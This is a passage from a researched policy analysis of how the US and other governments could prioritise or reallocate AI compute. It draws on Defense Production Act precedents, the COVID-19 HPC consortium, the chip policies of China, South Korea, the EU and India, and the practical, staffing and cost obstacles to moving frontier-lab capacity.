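Two weeks after Horizon's announcement, the military news service DVIDS published *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*. In it, Gregory Gillette, Warp Speed's senior counsel, said that officials approved a priority rating only after fully understanding its "second and third order effects". The article does not mention Tepezza. Officials may have foreseen the shortage and accepted it, which would be easy to defend when thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day. Or they may have known only that Catalent had other customers.

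Agencies placed 73 priority ratings for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021, according to *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. One vaccine maker warned the auditors that the ratings could reduce the supplies available for other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department later developed a template for staff to assess how a rating would affect a supplier's other contracts. Few displaced products are as well documented as Tepezza, so it is hard to say how often the other ratings had a similar effect. Many of them covered goods such as respirators, and displaced buyers of those goods might only have had to wait longer.

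GAO also describes how more than ten companies with rated orders sought the same scarce material, meltblown fabric, which goes into both respirators and ventilators. Their ratings did not help them much against one another, and officials ended up helping them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. The same problem could easily recur with chips. If the Pentagon, the spy agencies and the Energy Department all placed rated orders for the same Nvidia racks, someone would still have to decide among them.

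### The supercomputers that companies lent in 2020

During the same pandemic, the US government obtained a large amount of computing power without ordering anyone to provide it. According to DCD, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began when Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, called the White House science office in March 2020 to ask how IBM could help. The White House announced the consortium on 22 March. It took less than a week to form and did not require "sheaves of contracts", according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *From animation to medicinal plants, COVID-19 HPC Consortium broadens scope*.

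The Energy Department gave the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium access to national laboratory machines, including Summit, one of the fastest computers in the world. Members included IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, NASA and several universities. Foreign institutions joined later, as did Japan's Fugaku, which had just become the world's fastest supercomputer (Nextgov, *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, 2020).

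Researchers applied through a single entry point. Reviewers, some of them from IBM, judged each proposal on its scientific merit and urgency, and the consortium matched the successful ones with suitable machines. Researchers used the machines for free to study the structure of the virus, look for possible drugs and model how the disease spread.

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's pooled capacity grew from 330 petaflops in March 2020 to 600 in November, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* gives later totals of 603 petaflops, 114 projects and 49,800 graphics processors, the type of chip that AI companies use. That number of processors is about 3 per cent of OpenAI's total at the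 end of 2025, counted in H100 equivalents, and the consortium's chips were older and slower than H100s.

These totals describe the machines that members made available. They don't show how many hours the 114 projects used, which could be a small part of the machines' capacity. The U.S. Department of Energy put the commercial cost of the resources at more than $1 billion, but that figure also covers everything offered, whether or not it was used. Similarly, the pledges of compute credits to the Genesis Mission don't show how much compute will be used.

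No member appears to have reported that a paying customer lost capacity. This is unsurprising because much of the computing came from public laboratories and universities, which mostly serve scientists, and the cloud companies decided how much to give and could choose hours when their machines were less busy. The people most likely to have lost out were researchers in other fields whose jobs waited longer to run on Summit.

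The consortium has several weaknesses as a model for AI in 2026. Its members gave computing to a popular cause for a limited time, while an intelligence agency that runs a frontier model every day needs capacity indefinitely. Simulations can usually wait until a machine is free, but an analyst querying a model wants an answer immediately. The consortium also supported only "open, publishable activities", according to the National Science Foundation's presentation *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. That openness probably helps explain how it could start without many contracts. Companies lending chips for classified work would need security clearances, separate networks and agreements about who owns the results.

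The same presentation recommends keeping a standing process for reviewing proposals and dealing with providers, so that it is ready for the next crisis. *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* (Thomas, 2021) reports that members used the consortium's first anniversary to discuss a broader organisation to mobilise supercomputers in future emergencies. A White House blueprint later that year called the idea a National Strategic Computing Reserve. OpenAI used a similar name, strategic compute, in its 2026 proposal to Congress, but it wants the government to have dedicated machines before an emergency, whereas a reserve modelled on the consortium would borrow other people's machines during one. Borrowing is much cheaper, but it works only if the owners can spare the machines.

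### An idle oil field and a shortage of transformers

The government also used the DPA on energy in 2026, in ways that took little or nothing from existing customers.

On 13 March, two weeks after US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the Texas company Sable Offshore to restart the Santa Ynez oil field off southern California. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) blames state policies for making the region and its military forces dependent on foreign oil. The field's three platforms, pipelines and processing plant can produce about 50,000 barrels a day (Fortune, 2026). The field had been shut since one of its pipelines burst in May 2015 (Pacific Coast Business Times, 2026).

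Despite its official name, the "Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order" displaced no customers, because the pipeline had carried no oil for almost 11 years. Sable restarted operations the day after the order, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026), so the company was evidently ready and willing. The order was aimed at California, which had opposed the restart. The state sued on 23 March, arguing that the order unlawfully overrode state law, state court orders and a consent decree that a federal court had approved (complaint summarised in Bloomberg Government's *California AG Sues Trump Govt on Sable Pipeline Order*, 2026).

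A similar order for AI could cover a finished data centre that a state will not allow to switch on its gas turbines. It would add computing capacity, but the burden would fall on the neighbours whom the state rules protect. The comparison fails for a data centre that is already running, because working AI chips rarely sit unused for long, let alone a decade. Still, the speed of the original order shows that an administration can use the Act's priority and allocation powers within a day when the company wants to comply.

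On 20 April President Trump signed five more determinations under a different part of the Act, Title III, which lets the government pay for new production. They cover grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (White House, 2026), on grid equipment, and *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (White House, 2026), on large energy projects, both rely on the national energy emergency he declared in January 2025. The five determinations let the Energy Department offer grants, loans and promises to buy, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) notes that they do not directly require companies to do anything.

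Electrical transformers matter to AI because new data centres wait years for a grid connection. More transformers would eventually mean more compute for everyone, so the determinations are meant to increase supply rather than reallocate it. They cannot help an agency that needs chips this month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes that President Biden issued similar determinations in June 2022, which also included transformers. Transformers were on the list again four years later, which suggests that this method works slowly. In the meantime, some buyers could be displaced if the government uses a purchase commitment to claim the first transformers from an expanded factory.

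### Comparing drug slots with chip-hours

Tepezza is the best of these cases for predicting what a forced reallocation of compute would do, because it is the only one that involved capacity a commercial customer had already booked. Time on Catalent's production line, like time on a rack of chips, cannot be stored, so a customer who loses December cannot get it back in January. Customers also reserve both well ahead, so a displaced customer finds that others have already booked the next few months.

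The two products differ in what a company can store. Suppose that replacement supply takes $R$ weeks to arrive and existing stock lasts $S$ weeks. Customers then go without for

$$G = \max(0,\; R - S)$$

Counting from Horizon's announcement, $R$ was about 17 weeks and $S$ about two, which gives the gap of 15 weeks. With four months of vials in a warehouse, hardly any patient would have missed a dose. A lab cannot stockpile answers to questions that users have not yet asked, so for inference $S$ is close to zero and a cut takes effect immediately. For training, $S$ is large, because a finished model doesn't wear out and a lab that loses its training chips can keep selling last month's model for as long as customers want it.

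Compute has a great advantage in replacement time $R$. Horizon could not quickly move Tepezza to another factory because a new site needs its own FDA approval. It had begun looking for a second manufacturer early in 2020 and expected to have one working by the end of 2021. A lab can move a model to another data centre much faster if the model already runs on the type of chip used there and the site has room. Most labs that rent compute also use several providers, whereas Horizon depended on one plant for its most important product. This advantage shrinks in a general shortage, when other data centres are full too, and disappears if the government sends orders to every large provider at once.

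Compute is also easier to divide. A filling line handles one product at a time, so each slot went either to the vaccine or to Tepezza. A cloud provider can take a tenth of a lab's racks, and the lab can spread the loss over millions of users, who each wait a few seconds longer or get a few fewer messages, or concentrate it in the busiest hours. Horizon could ration only crudely, by turning away new patients to protect existing ones. A lab could do the same by closing new sign-ups. It also wouldn't need a regulator's permission to get more out of its remaining capacity.

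A lab would be more likely than Horizon to lose customers for good. Horizon's patients came back because no other approved drug existed. A programmer whose AI assistant slows down can switch to a competitor's the same afternoon and may never return. A lab could therefore permanently lose the kind of sales that Horizon only postponed, unless the order hit its competitors equally hard.

Finally, a compute order would be harder to detect. Tepezza made up about 37 per cent of Horizon's sales in 2020, so when the drug became completely unavailable, the company could hardly avoid explaining why. A lab that lost 2 or 3 per cent of its chips would have a much smaller loss to explain.

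## How other governments direct compute

Unnamed sources have said that a leading Chinese lab missed a launch date partly because the government had encouraged it to train on a domestic brand of chip, and the training failed. The government took no chips from the lab. Nobody appears to have reported a leading US lab missing a launch date even partly because of its government's policy on chips.

A government can take capacity that companies already use, buy new capacity, or decide who gets chips that have not yet reached a data centre. China directs deliveries of new chips. South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union mostly buy new capacity, and India subsidises rentals. None of them is known to have taken chips that a commercial lab was already using.

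### China decides who gets the next chip

Chinese labs get advanced chips from domestic makers and from Nvidia, and officials reportedly influence both supplies. The domestic bottleneck is SMIC, the country's largest contract chip maker, which Huawei relies on for its Ascend AI processors. *America’s semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) cites people familiar with the matter who said that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributes its output, trying to put Huawei's needs first.

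This is the closest foreign parallel to an American allocation order. SMIC's other customers would presumably wait longer, though the report names no company that lost its place in the queue. Labs that use Ascend chips might benefit, while labs that prefer another Chinese design lose out.

Better distribution could not end the shortage. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said that five times the projected output might still not meet Chinese demand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2025). Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out by August 2026. Beijing is therefore also backing new production. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes expansion by SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and several chip makers linked to Huawei.

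Officials have changed their position on Nvidia's chips several times:

- In August 2025 they warned companies off the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives security and quality as the reasons.
- In September they reportedly told technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia's newest low-powered chips for the Chinese market. A reported directive in November required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.
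- In July 2026, seven months after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 in China, they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
- By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

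By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, cites two unnamed people for that figure. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stockpile equals about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

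Companies are paying more because of the restriction. One of Reuters' sources said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers use intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US export rules allow.

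Beijing's aim is to protect its chip industry. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly allowed the H200 purchases for training and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. They were therefore influencing both who got the chips and what they were used for, without asking for any of the compute themselves.

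### Official statements and unnamed sources

Almost everything known about how the Chinese government directs compute comes from unnamed sources. None of these reports quotes a published order that divides up SMIC's output or sets a company's H200 quota. China's industry ministry and its economic planning agency did not respond when Reuters asked about the Hong Kong stockpile. A Chinese embassy spokesperson responded to the July report with a general statement about cooperation that neither confirmed nor denied the new policy.

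The on-record evidence comes from Americans and concerns results, such as how many chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said that the H200 had not yet earned the company anything there and that she did not know whether China would allow any imports.

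The small number of exports is most likely due to a hold-up on the Chinese side rather than slow licensing in Washington. Reuters reported in May that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and chips that have reached Hong Kong have already left Nvidia. The evidence for the SMIC intervention is weaker because it comes from a single newspaper's unnamed sources and no shipment figures support it.

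### Why DeepSeek's R2 was late

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, surprised the industry in January 2025 with its efficient R1 model and planned to launch a successor, R2, in May. Regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Persistent technical problems kept DeepSeek from completing a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. By mid-August R2 was about three months late.

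Other sources gave different reasons for the delay. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025), The Information had blamed US limits on Nvidia's H20 chip in June and added that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. People familiar with DeepSeek's operations told Wei and colleagues that a chip shortage had delayed its latest model, probably the same one.

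All three accounts could be true. A failed training run wastes chip time, and a lab that is short of chips cannot easily start again on other hardware. Improving a disappointing model takes more experiments, which also need chips. R2 might have been late even without the Chinese government's encouragement, because the US government had already made Nvidia's chips scarce. The Financial Times account is the most specific about what went wrong, so the switch to Huawei probably delayed R2 somewhat, but nobody has established how much of the delay it caused.

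Regulators seem to have encouraged DeepSeek to switch away from Nvidia chips rather than ordered it to, since it returned to Nvidia without any reported penalty. Even this apparently mild pressure seems to have affected a release date. Changing the type of chip in the middle of a lab's plans can therefore do more harm than removing a small share of the chips it already uses.

### How Chinese labs adapted

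Chinese labs have since changed how they design models. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced that its V3.1 model used a new eight-bit number format designed for upcoming domestic chips. Huawei's best chip at the time did not directly support such formats, so The Decoder interpreted the change as mainly about compatibility with future hardware. Because DeepSeek announced the change itself, this is the best-documented effect on a Chinese product, though users would hardly have noticed it.

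DeepSeek still plans to train models on Huawei chips. Liang told investors in 2026 that he expected training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The lab plans to use the new Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its V5 model in 2027, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

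Liang met investors in May 2026, and a transcript of the meeting leaked. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), the version published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and also mentions 16,000 of Huawei's 950 cards. Liang thought that domestic chips' software problems would be solved within a year and that production capacity was the real bottleneck. He also blamed the chip shortage for part of the talent gap between China and the United States, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

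The site warned that software had transcribed the recording and might have got numbers wrong. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek said the content was genuine, but that DeepSeek did not respond. The figure of 20,000 is at least plausible. TechNode put DeepSeek's earlier stock at 50,000 Nvidia chips, of which 30,000 were H20s. An H20 does about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stock was equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s. A quota of 10,000 H200s would increase the compute of a lab that size by about half.

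Other companies have completed training runs on Chinese chips. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) relays a Chinese state newspaper's account of three cases. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, and got 15 to 30 per cent more work out of them by adapting the model and software to the hardware. The delivery company Meituan used 50,000 domestic accelerators, and ByteDance completed the main training stage of a model on Chinese chips. The newspaper has an interest in showing that self-sufficiency works, and finishing a run doesn't show how good the model is or how much faster the training would have been on Nvidia's chips.

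In December 2026 the founder of the Chinese start-up MiniMax publicly called the lack of computing power the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, which he gave 50 points out of 100. MiniMax had redesigned everything from the model's structure to the hardware to save compute. He did not blame Beijing for the shortage, and US export controls are the more obvious cause, but the H200s in Hong Kong would have eased it.

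### South Korea lends chips to competing teams

South Korea lets a few teams use state-funded accelerators and withdraws access from those that fail its reviews. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The teams' target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign models. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months, eliminating some until two remained.

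The plan gave each supported team about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips at first and about 1,000 later. The ministry first rented chips from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also competing in the program. It then spent about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) on about 13,000 more chips, which private cloud companies host. Renting may have used capacity that other customers wanted, while the purchases added capacity.

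The first review, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. A model also had to be sufficiently original. Naver Cloud failed that test because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The only other team to leave was NC AI. The ministry later gave a place to Motif Technologies, a start-up.

An eliminated team loses its state-funded chips, help with data and its official status as a national-model developer. This hurts a small company much more than it hurts Naver, which runs its own data centres and can keep selling its models. The effect is easy to observe because the ministry announces what each team has lost and when. But losing a public benefit is different from losing chips that a lab was paying for, and 500 B200s are less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

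### Public machines in Britain and the EU

The British government and the EU have built their own computers and reserve time on them for public purposes. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest British machine for AI research, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia superchips. When the government announced funding for the machine in 2023, it promised priority access for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute's priority may therefore delay other researchers' jobs, but it does not delay any company's customers.

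In the EU, a joint body called EuroHPC pays part of the cost of each supercomputer and receives a corresponding share of its computing time, while the host country controls much of the rest. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. EuroHPC's 2021 founding rules limited paid commercial use to a fifth of the EU's share. Newer programmes also offer free time to AI start-ups, so some companies get capacity they would otherwise have to rent.

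These machines take no compute from commercial users, because they never served any. Each has a few thousand or tens of thousands of chips, so its effect on chip deliveries to a frontier lab is probably too small to notice.

### Priority-rated orders under the EU Chips Act

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 contains a power that resembles a rated order under the Defense Production Act. The European Commission can require a chip maker to accept an order for products needed in a crisis and to fill it before its other obligations. The chip maker receives a fair price and protection from claims for breach of contract. The conditions are much stricter than in the United States:

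- A serious disruption must have caused a significant shortage of chips, and the shortage must prevent critical sectors such as energy, health or defence from getting or repairing essential products.
- The Council, in which the member states' ministers vote, must declare a crisis stage on a proposal from the Commission. It can last up to 12 months before an extension.
- The factory must have a special status under the Act, or its owner must have accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money.

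The Council had not declared a crisis stage by the end of 2025, so no company had received such an order. It did not do so even when a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, left European carmakers short of basic chips that autumn. The Dutch government intervened in the company on its own, under a 1952 national law.

Even if the Council declared a crisis, the power would do little to help an agency run AI models. It covers chip production, not time in a data centre, and the leading AI chips come from Taiwan, where the Commission cannot issue orders.

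### India's rented pool

India's government subsidises access to chips owned by private cloud companies. The companies had offered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the rental price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Supply grows if the companies buy new chips for the scheme. If they move existing ones into it, their other customers have fewer to rent and may pay more. No provider or customer appears to have reported losing capacity this way.

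### Which methods change products

| Government | Method | Was private capacity already in use taken? | Visible effect on companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Steers domestic output and Nvidia imports; presses labs to use domestic chips | No known case | A late model, according to unnamed sources; models redesigned for domestic chips |
| South Korea | Rents and buys chips, then lends them to selected teams | No, though rented chips may have had other potential users | Teams lose state-funded chips when eliminated |
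| UK and EU | Build public machines and reserve time on them | No | Free or cheaper computing for some start-ups; no known loss |
| EU | Can order chip makers to put crisis orders first | No, power unused by the end of 2025 | None |
| India | Subsidises the rent of private chips | No known case | Cheaper computing for approved users |

China's control of deliveries has the clearest effects on commercial products, mainly because Chinese labs have so little other compute. Even at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 50 times the compute that Liang described. An American lab that missed one delivery could keep its products running on the chips it already had.

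A longer interruption would hurt American labs too, because they plan on rapid growth. At the rate OpenAI grew in 2025, a lab that kept its existing chips but received no new ones for three months would have about 30 per cent less compute than it had planned. The US government could in principle cause such a gap by placing a rated order with Nvidia. Its motive would differ from Beijing's, though, because Nvidia is American and Washington has no domestic competitor to protect from it.

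DeepSeek's experience is most relevant to changes of hardware. A large government order for one type of chip, such as the Grace Blackwell chips that US spy agencies want, could leave a lab with enough total computing power but too few of the chips its training software was written for. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it has more experience moving work between them than DeepSeek had in 2025. A lab that trains mainly on one type would be more vulnerable. It could probably keep serving its current models on other chips, as DeepSeek did with Huawei's, but its next model would be late.

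## How much compute could be moved, and how fast

Compute can change hands within weeks when both sides want it to. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced a deal to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, available "within the month". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June.

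Few government requests would go as smoothly. The machines were already running commercial work, SpaceX was preparing a newer site for its own training, Anthropic's engineers knew how to run Claude on Nvidia chips, and nobody had to handle classified files.

### Secure buildings and cleared staff

Commercial data centres are of little use for classified work, which needs separate, approved sites, and new ones take time to build. In 2024 xAI took a little over four months to turn a former Electrolux building into the first 100,000-chip phase of Colossus 1. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) says 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. The Energy Department brought Lux, a new supercomputer, online in less than a year, which it describes as a major milestone. A site for top-secret work would probably take longer than Colossus did, because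 it needs security approval as well as chips, power and cooling.

Staff are a separate problem, because most of the people who know how to keep a frontier model running work for the lab that made it. Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a meaningful share of employees at such labs hold visas or dual citizenship. Many of them would struggle to get a security clearance. Hallard also expects classified projects to divide a company's workforce into people who can discuss the work and people who can't.

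### Protecting the weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A frontier model's weights may take up several terabytes. At an assumed 10 gigabits per second, five terabytes take a little over an hour to copy, so the file's size is no obstacle to moving a model, though keeping the copy safe is much harder.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, describes labs' security using a scale from the think tank RAND. Level 2 protects only against low-priority attacks by capable hackers, level 3 against insiders and the best criminal groups, and levels 4 and 5 against nation states. In the scenario, the leading lab is still at level 2 in early 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible government-led effort, makes the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party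 has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. Outsiders can't easily check that, but if it is true, storing a copy of a model in a secure government facility does little for security while the original stays at the lab, and it gives spies a second target.

The lab can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the agency send questions to the model. The agency then has to trust those servers with whatever its questions reveal. OpenAI avoided this by putting its o3 model on Los Alamos's own supercomputer, but a lab has to repeat that kind of transfer for every new model.

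### Chips that can work together

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections, and the slowest chip can hold up the rest. A government that took 20,000 chips from each of ten data centres would not have the equivalent of a single 200,000-chip training cluster. Engineers can train a model across several sites, but it is harder.

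Colossus 1 shows that even one building can be awkward. Epoch AI's history of the site lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s. Together they equal 276,000 H100s, which implies that each B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. If engineers gave every chip an equal share of one training job, the B200s would spend most of their time waiting, and the cluster would perform like 230,000 H100s:

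$$1 - \frac{230{,}000}{276{,}000} \approx 17\%$$

They could recover some of that loss by giving the faster chips more work.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* says the mix of chips made the site unusable for training xAI's Grok, so Anthropic uses it for inference. Inference is far less demanding because a single rack can hold a complete model and the racks don't have to work in step. "Unusable" is probably too strong, since xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the chips in February 2025, before the B200s arrived. But the mix may help explain why SpaceX was willing to give up the building.

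A lab's software also ties it to particular chips. If the government took Google-designed chips from Anthropic and gave them to a lab that writes its software for Nvidia's, that lab might need months to adapt, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips suggests.

Hallard is more optimistic about hardware, arguing that a competing lab "immediately knows how to integrate new GPUs". That seems right for the kinds of chips the lab already uses. Hallard estimates that a government could repurpose existing capacity within weeks, if the new user can get it running, whereas orders for new chips take months or years.

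### Why a lab is unlike a steel mill

Even with suitable buildings and chips, a government would still need people to make the next model. The Defense Production Act comes from an economy of steel and ships, in which officials could redirect a plant and expect it to keep making the same product. Hallard accepts that frontier labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with their land, gas turbines and enormous capital costs. But labs, unlike steel mills, have no reliable recipe to follow when they try to make a better model. Researchers choose settings under time pressure, some experiments work for reasons nobody understands, and much of what the staff learn is never written down.

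The staff can also leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough to turn down higher pay. Hallard's best evidence is that Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had still not rejoined the top US labs by early 2026. The government cannot force staff to stay, because its priority powers exempt employment contracts.

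Hallard then imagines how coercion could destroy what the government wanted:

1. Officials obtain a lab's current model on their own terms. Within three months it is no longer among the best.
2. They demand a newer model, retrained to stop refusing certain military requests. The lab complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual.
3. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganise.
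4. Investors start to worry about political interference. The lab can't raise enough money for the computing it has promised to buy, although officials have not taken a single chip.
5. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work. By then other labs have overtaken it.

Hallard says that the specifics are invented. The Meta example shows that a company cannot quickly reach the frontier by spending money, but Meta's researchers joined by choice, so it is only indirect evidence about coercion. Anthropic's experience over the year is a better test. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and it had to switch off two models under a June order, but it still released new ones in September. The test is incomplete because nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model, which is where the decline begins in Hallard's story.

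Hallard also says the argument may weaken because labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government could wait until labs reach that point before trying to coerce them.

### Buying answers from a working lab

Most of these obstacles disappear if the government buys inference from a lab. The lab keeps its weights, software and staff, and the agency doesn't need a huge connected cluster. The agency also gets new models as the lab releases them, rather than being left with an outdated copy. Resignations matter less too, because a finished model keeps working after the people who trained it leave.

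The National Security Agency (NSA) did roughly this in 2026. Officials told the New York Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the agency to keep using Anthropic's model to get around the chip shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the article.

An agency may need little capacity to answer ordinary questions. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a full 72-chip rack finishes about 670 requests a second. If 30,000 analysts each sent one such request a minute, they would send 500 a second. A few racks might be enough, even though real hardware is slower and a frontier model may need more compute per request than the one Epoch AI modelled. AI agents that search code all day could need more capacity, because each one can send requests continuously.

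When the government buys inference from a lab, secret work still needs an approved site, and the lab still controls the model, including which requests it refuses. The government therefore has good reasons to want its own machines as well.

### Government requests beside private spending

The sums the US government has sought or received look small beside what the largest technology companies spend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives their latest plans for capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. SpaceX plans up to $88 billion more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the first four at $720 billion to $740 billion. Dividing the $9 billion request for intelligence chips and the $2.4 billion in Genesis commitments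 by the midpoint gives

$$\frac{9}{730} \approx 1.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2.4}{730} \approx 0.3\%$$

The four companies spend $9 billion in about four and a half days and $2.4 billion in a little over one day. Using the Energy Department's latest total for the Genesis commitments, $2.5 billion, barely changes the result.

These percentages are a poor measure of how many working chips the government would take, for several reasons:

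- Much of the spending is not on chips. Google spent about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion that quarter.
- Money spent in 2026 may not produce a working rack until much later. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.
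- Chips that serve customers today came out of earlier budgets.
- Not all of the $9 billion or the Genesis total is for chips, and some of the Genesis pledges run for years.

If all four companies spent 65 per cent on servers and networking, as Google did, the $9 billion would equal 1.9 per cent of their combined spending on that equipment.

A comparison with one lab gives a different impression. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion. At the same cost per chip, $9 billion would pay for

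$$\frac{9}{12.9} \times 276{,}000 \approx 193{,}000 \text{ H100 equivalents}$$

This equals about 16 per cent of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true figure could be higher, because newer chips provide more compute for the money, or lower, because secure buildings cost more. A purchase of that size would barely affect the industry as a whole, but an order that took the same number of chips from Anthropic would remove about a sixth of its compute.

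The government already has substantial supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission* puts the total power of the department's machines at about 230 megawatts, roughly two thirds that of Colossus 1. It puts their combined speed at more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 billion billion calculations a second), seven times Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 1. That would mean more than ten times as many calculations per megawatt. Newer chips could explain some of the difference, but the department counts "low precision" calculations, probably in a coarser number format than Epoch AI uses, so power is the safer comparison.

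Buying new capacity would also put the government in a long queue. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. These commitments cover more than chips, but they are about a hundred times as large as the intelligence request.

### How large a national AI project could be

Far larger transfers exist only in estimates and scenarios. In July 2025, Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, asked what would happen if the US government started a national AI project, pooled private compute under it, and spent as large a share of GDP as it had on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. Apollo peaked at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

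They estimated the largest possible training run in FLOP, the number of basic calculations it would use. With three years of spending at the Apollo level, their sum is

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 2.44\times10^{11} \times 2.2\times10^{10} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}$$

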